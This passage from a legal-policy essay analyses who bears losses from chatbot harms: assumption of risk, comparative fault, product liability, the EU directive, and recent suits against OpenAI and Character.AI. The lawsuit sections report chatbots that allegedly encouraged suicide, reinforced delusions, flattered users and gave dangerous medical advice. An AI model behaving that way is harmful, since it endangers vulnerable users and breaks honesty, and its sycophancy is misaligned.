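An assembly could meet Hansson's objection that people can only accept or reject a finished project by letting its members help decide, for example, how much of a tokenizer's vocabulary each language should get. But random selection might exclude the people most affected. If one user in 500 writes in Amharic, a randomly selected panel of 150 has about a 74% chance of including none of them, so the organisers would have to reserve seats for them.

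Under the five tests, even a well-chosen panel could not accept a risk for the woman in Addis Ababa unless she had authorised it to decide for her. The panel's approval could still show that the developer had treated Amharic speakers fairly. When a choice must be the same for everybody, fair treatment may be a more realistic aim than collecting millions of individual consents.

### Sorting the risks

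Whether telling people more would help depends on who can use the information and whether anybody has it.

| Stage | What a user could act on | What only an expert could use | What the developer may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Her chats will train later models unless she opts out. | Lists of crawled sites, and the filtering rules | Which false or planted pages passed the filters |
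| Tokenization | The chatbot no longer receives her earlier messages. | The token premium for each language | Very little, since it can count the tokens |
| Pretraining | The model gave conflicting answers, or nobody has tested it on medicines in her language. | Error rates by subject, and measures of calibration | Which rare facts the model has wrong |
| Fine-tuning | The chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong. | Raters' guidelines, and results of tests for sycophancy and cheating | Side effects that no test has revealed |
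| Deployment | A less capable model wrote this answer, or an update removed a safeguard. | System prompts, change logs and numerical formats | Bugs that nobody has found |

The messages in the second column are short, and a deployer could show most of them when they matter. It should not show them all at once, because that would recreate the overload that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. The information in the third column helps users only if an expert acts on it or explains it in plain language.

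The last column depends partly on how thoroughly the developer has looked for problems. If OpenAI had tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy before launch, for example, it could have told users what it found. But no practical search will find every false sentence in trillions of tokens, and a deployer cannot warn the woman about the health blog until somebody finds it.

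## Who bears the loss when the user did not accept the risk

When a language model's wrong answer injures someone, she initially bears the hospital bills and lost wages herself. A company has to reimburse her only if the law gives her a claim against it. Showing that she never accepted the risk removes one of the company's defences, but she still needs legal grounds for the claim.

### The defence and its two conditions

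Assumption of risk reduces or defeats a claim by someone who faced a danger knowingly and voluntarily. To prove the knowledge part, according to Stein, an American defendant must show that the injured person knew the facts that made the situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, and appreciated the nature and extent of the danger.

A person *expressly* assumes a risk if she agrees beforehand, usually in a signed waiver, not to hold the other party responsible for its carelessness. Stein reports that at least 46 states allowed such waivers in January 2022. Courts enforce them mostly for optional pastimes such as skiing, and often refuse to let them excuse gross negligence. Courts are also reluctant to enforce waivers that people sign to get a job, a home or medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court struck down a release that a hospital had required a patient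 to sign on admission. Someone who uses a chatbot to write limericks is in much the same position as the skier, but someone who asks it about medicines because she cannot afford a doctor is closer to the hospital patient.

Assumption of risk is *implied* if a court infers it from what the injured person did. *Primary* implied assumption covers dangers inherent in an activity, such as falling while skiing, where the defendant was not careless. In *secondary* implied assumption, the defendant was careless, and the injured person knew of the danger but went ahead anyway. Many states, including California, now treat secondary assumption as *comparative fault*, which divides the loss by share of fault. If a jury finds a user 25% responsible for an injury that cost her $20,000, she recovers $15,000.

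Sugarman (1997), in *Assumption of Risk*, thinks judges should stop using the phrase. He imagines a plastic surgeon who tells him that she might operate carelessly and distort his face. He trusts her and takes the chance, and her hand slips. He can still sue, because he accepted the physical risk but never agreed to bear the financial loss. The same is true of a user who reads that a chatbot can make mistakes and then asks it a question.

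### Whether the defence fits AI

Stein points out that when a technology is new, a company can easily show that early adopters acted voluntarily, because they are eager to try it. The company would struggle to meet the other condition, that they knew the risks, because the technology is unfamiliar and hard to understand. If judges read the defence broadly, most injured users would lose, and if they read it narrowly, almost no AI company could use it.

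Chatbots are now familiar enough that a company could prove most users knew about errors in general, but it would be much harder to prove that they knew about an upstream choice. Stein cites a 1987 Nebraska case, *Rahmig v. Mosley Machinery*, in which a machine with a deficient hydraulic system injured a man. The court held that he could not have assumed the risk of that design without knowing about the deficiency. By the same reasoning, the woman in Addis Ababa could not have assumed the risk that the model would stop receiving her message about the allergy.

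Stein would keep the defence but borrow two features from informed consent. Companies would have to disclose more before they could rely on the defence. Courts would stop asking what the injured person actually knew, except when that person had specialised knowledge, and would hold everyone else to what a reasonable person would have known and appreciated. Otherwise, Stein argues, people could enjoy a new technology while staying ignorant of dangers that others understand.

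The objective test would help companies when a loss comes from an ordinary wrong answer, because a reasonable person knows by now that chatbots make mistakes. It would do little to help them when the loss comes from tokenization or fine-tuning, which reasonable people know almost nothing about. Stein recognises that her disclosure proposal has a weakness, because a user who ignored the existing warnings will struggle to prove that one more would have changed what they did.

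In *Risks Not Assumed*, Chamberlain (2026) rejects the assumption-of-risk defence for harms caused by AI. He argues that many people are unaware of the dangers, that these dangers fall outside the doctrine's established bounds, and that applying it would revive its harsh older form. Developers could instead limit their liability by building their products thoughtfully and reasonably.

For most upstream choices, a narrow reading of Stein's "knowing" condition leads to nearly the same conclusion as Chamberlain's. Chamberlain's worry that developers will escape liability completely is most serious where the defence still defeats the whole claim, because a careless company would still pay part of the loss where courts divide it. A blanket rule also seems too broad, since it would cover the programmer who read Anthropic's explanation that a lower reasoning setting was faster but slightly worse,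 and kept that setting.

That programmer was not careless, so comparative fault cannot entirely replace consent. In *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, Simons (2002) defends consent as a reason for limiting liability that is distinct from the victim's fault. On that view, the programmer's complaint about the slightly worse results is weak even though she did nothing foolish.

### What the courts have decided so far

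Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Garcia could sue over the app as a defective product because of its design, but not because of the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, so a company further up the supply chain may be liable to an end user with whom it has no contract. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

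In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenage boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a response quoted by Futurism, it blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. According to Gizmodo, he allegedly broke the rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for a forbidden purpose, and getting around its safety measures. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also relied on the clause in its terms that limits its liability.

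Misuse is a different defence from assumption of risk. A user who violates a rule against a certain use may have broken the contract, but that does not show that he knew how the chatbot might respond or agreed to bear the consequences. The company also cannot easily call the use unforeseeable, because it evidently foresaw it when it wrote the rule. OpenAI has a stronger argument about causation. It points out that the boy had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used ChatGPT, and a court may have to decide how much difference the chatbot made.

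In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegation that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, partly because it reinforced users' delusions. More families have sued since, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* shows that they were still fighting their cases in San Francisco on 1 December. One of the new plaintiffs is a father in Lebanon.

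Two suits from 2026 are closer to the case of the woman in Addis Ababa. In July, a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, and so was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

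OpenAI can answer that it tells users in its terms not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. But if a court agreed that ChatGPT had acted as a doctor, OpenAI would also have to overcome *Tunkl*, under which California hospitals generally cannot make patients sign away negligence claims.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and falsely presenting its product as generally "trustworthy and reliable". They mention dangerous medical advice among the harms, and treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. If a state proves that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's reliability, the company will have more trouble arguing that users knew how unreliable it was.

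People who never used a chatbot cannot have accepted its risks by using it. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

None of these rulings decides whether a user assumed the risk of an upstream choice. They decide which claims may go ahead, and where.

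### Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the company was careless, while under strict product liability she must show that a product was defective, and for some kinds of defect the maker's care is irrelevant. Courts have hesitated to apply strict liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

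The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot company can fairly compare a false answer to the mushroom book, but the comparison is weaker when the complaint is about the software. The newspaper printed the same words for everyone, while a chatbot composes its answer from whatever part of the user's conversation it receives. If the software drops a user's message about an allergy without telling her, the fault is in how the program works, and a court could find the design defective without judging any idea the chatbot expressed.

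The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. Several of its rules bear on upstream choices:

- The maker remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
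- A contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to the injured person.
- The maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
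- The court may also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely to be right.

The ban on exclusions means that a European consumer's click could not defeat or cap a claim under the directive. But the directive mainly covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data, not a business's bill for extra tokens. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so companies will probably cite the horseradish case when someone sues over a false answer. European courts will have to distinguish the software from the information. The directive would probably not help the woman in Addis Ababa, because she used the chatbot and fell ill outside the EU.

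California has taken a smaller step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* gives the factual basis for such a rule, which is that people exert control at every step of building AI, from selecting data to tuning. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still use any other affirmative defence, which includes assumption of risk. They may also dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

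The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, provided the developers publish model cards and certain design information. The RISE Act resembles the learned intermediary rule for drugs and, like that rule, would not help users who have no professional to check the answer. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when its term ends in January 2027.

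### How the rules would treat each stage

A company can be free of fault even when the user accepted no risk. Sugarman gives the example of a spectator who knows nothing about baseball and is hit by a foul ball at her first game. She loses her case regardless of what she knew, because the stadium had put screens where the danger was greatest and could not reasonably have done more. A developer that searched its data carefully and still missed one false health blog could make the same argument.

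Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

burden < probability × loss

Suppose a deployer could spend $50,000 on a notice that tells users when their earlier messages have dropped out, and the notice would prevent ten injuries of $20,000 each. Omitting the notice would be careless under the formula, because it would save the deployer $50,000 but leave users with $200,000 in losses. The sums are much less certain for a hidden false page, because nobody knows how many injuries further searching would prevent.

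The table applies these rules to the five stages. It shows likely results, because courts have not yet settled most of these questions. The last column assumes that a court treats the fault as a fault in the software.

| Stage | Who could best prevent the harm | When a company would probably pay for negligence | What the EU directive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developer | An ordinary search would have found the false source. | The developer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. |
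| Tokenization | Deployer, by warning users | The model lost an important message and the user got no notice. | No contract term can cap a claim for injury, but higher bills are not covered. |
| Pretraining | Developer and deployer, by adding checks | A practicable check would have caught the guess. | The maker may pay without fault if the public was entitled to expect a safer product. |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever carried out the training | The company skipped a test for a known problem, such as sycophancy. | A court can order the company to disclose its test results. |
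| Deployment | Deployer | The company removed a safeguard carelessly, or missed a bug that routine tests would have found. | The maker answers for faulty updates under its control. |

An injured user may not know which row of the table describes her case. The woman in Addis Ababa would have seen the same sentence under any of the five histories. Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine* for this problem. If a model clearly violates a concrete expectation of safety, the user could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the company. He had more serious failures in mind, such as encouraging suicide, so a court might not apply the doctrine to a single wrong answer about medicines. It would fit a chatbot that approved an antibiotic for someone who had reported a reaction to it that day better than one that got a rare drug interaction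 wrong.

He also expects injured people to have trouble finding expert witnesses, because many independent specialists have worked for the leading developers, hold shares in them or need their permission to test models. The malfunction doctrine would reduce the need for experts.

### Arguments about making companies pay

The main argument for making companies pay is that they can prevent many of these harms and spread the cost of the rest. If a chatbot with 100 million users causes $20 million of injuries a year, compensation costs 20 cents per user. Without it, one person may face a $20,000 loss alone. But compensating people through lawsuits is expensive. Where public health care or private insurance already pays for treatment, it may protect users at a lower cost, although it gives the developer no reason to improve its model.

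Liability can also raise prices or make a company block health questions. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence accounts for benefits to society that a developer cannot charge for. If a developer had to pay for every harm, it might withdraw a service that helped far more people than it hurt. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, replies that negligence fails when a model behaves in ways nobody can yet predict or prevent, because the developer did not skip any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can itself be careless.

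Fear of lawsuits could lead developers to make chatbots too cautious about what they tell people, which was part of the Ninth Circuit's concern about books. This objection is strongest against liability for individual false sentences and weak against liability for failing to tell a user that the model no longer receives her earlier messages, since that notice does not restrict what the chatbot may discuss.

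Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. A test that reveals a danger may become evidence in court, so a company may prefer not to run it or not to publish the result. Society depends heavily on these companies to study their own models, so everyone could be less safe if they test less or withhold what they find. Liability could also make companies less willing to give users the better disclosure they need before they can accept any risk.

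Lawsuits also bring out information. Ramakrishnan notes that the Raine family and other plaintiffs have alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. One drawback of strict liability is that plaintiffs have less reason to look for such evidence if they can win without proving fault. To counter developers' incentive to stay ignorant of harm, he suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer fails to investigate or disclose it. He also wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is injured. Without such checks, a developer that tested for sycophancy and published a bad result could fare worse in court than one that never tested.

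### A fair share for users

Users should bear some losses even when a company was careless. The clearest case is an adult who ignores a specific warning that she understands and could easily follow. If the chatbot displayed a warning in Amharic that it no longer had her earlier messages and that she should repeat any allergies, and she ignored it, she could fairly bear a large part of the loss. So could someone who deliberately disabled a safeguard after reading what it did, though a child who did the same should bear much less.

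Hand's formula explains why ignoring a general warning is different from ignoring a specific one. Suppose one in 10,000 answers about medicines leads to a $20,000 injury. The expected loss is $2 per answer, and the time a trip to the pharmacist takes is worth more than that to most people, so a user who skips it is not obviously careless. Now suppose the chatbot warns her that it has given conflicting answers to her question, and that one in 100 such answers leads to the same injury. The expected loss rises to $200, and skipping the pharmacist is hard to defend. Most people don't calculate like this, but they can respond sensibly to a warning that identifies a dangerous answer.

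Even a specific warning should not always shift the whole loss to the person warned. In one of Stein's cases, an electrician put his ladder too close to an industrial robot and refused to move it when other workers warned him. The robot hit the ladder and he fell. The jury awarded over $3.5 million and found him only 2% at fault, largely because the supervisor on duty had almost no training in robots. That share looks low for someone who had ignored a direct warning, but the jury was right to consider the company's conduct too. Sugarman thinks a warning is not always enough and a defendant must sometimes reduce the danger, as a developer could by removing a known source of false drug advice.
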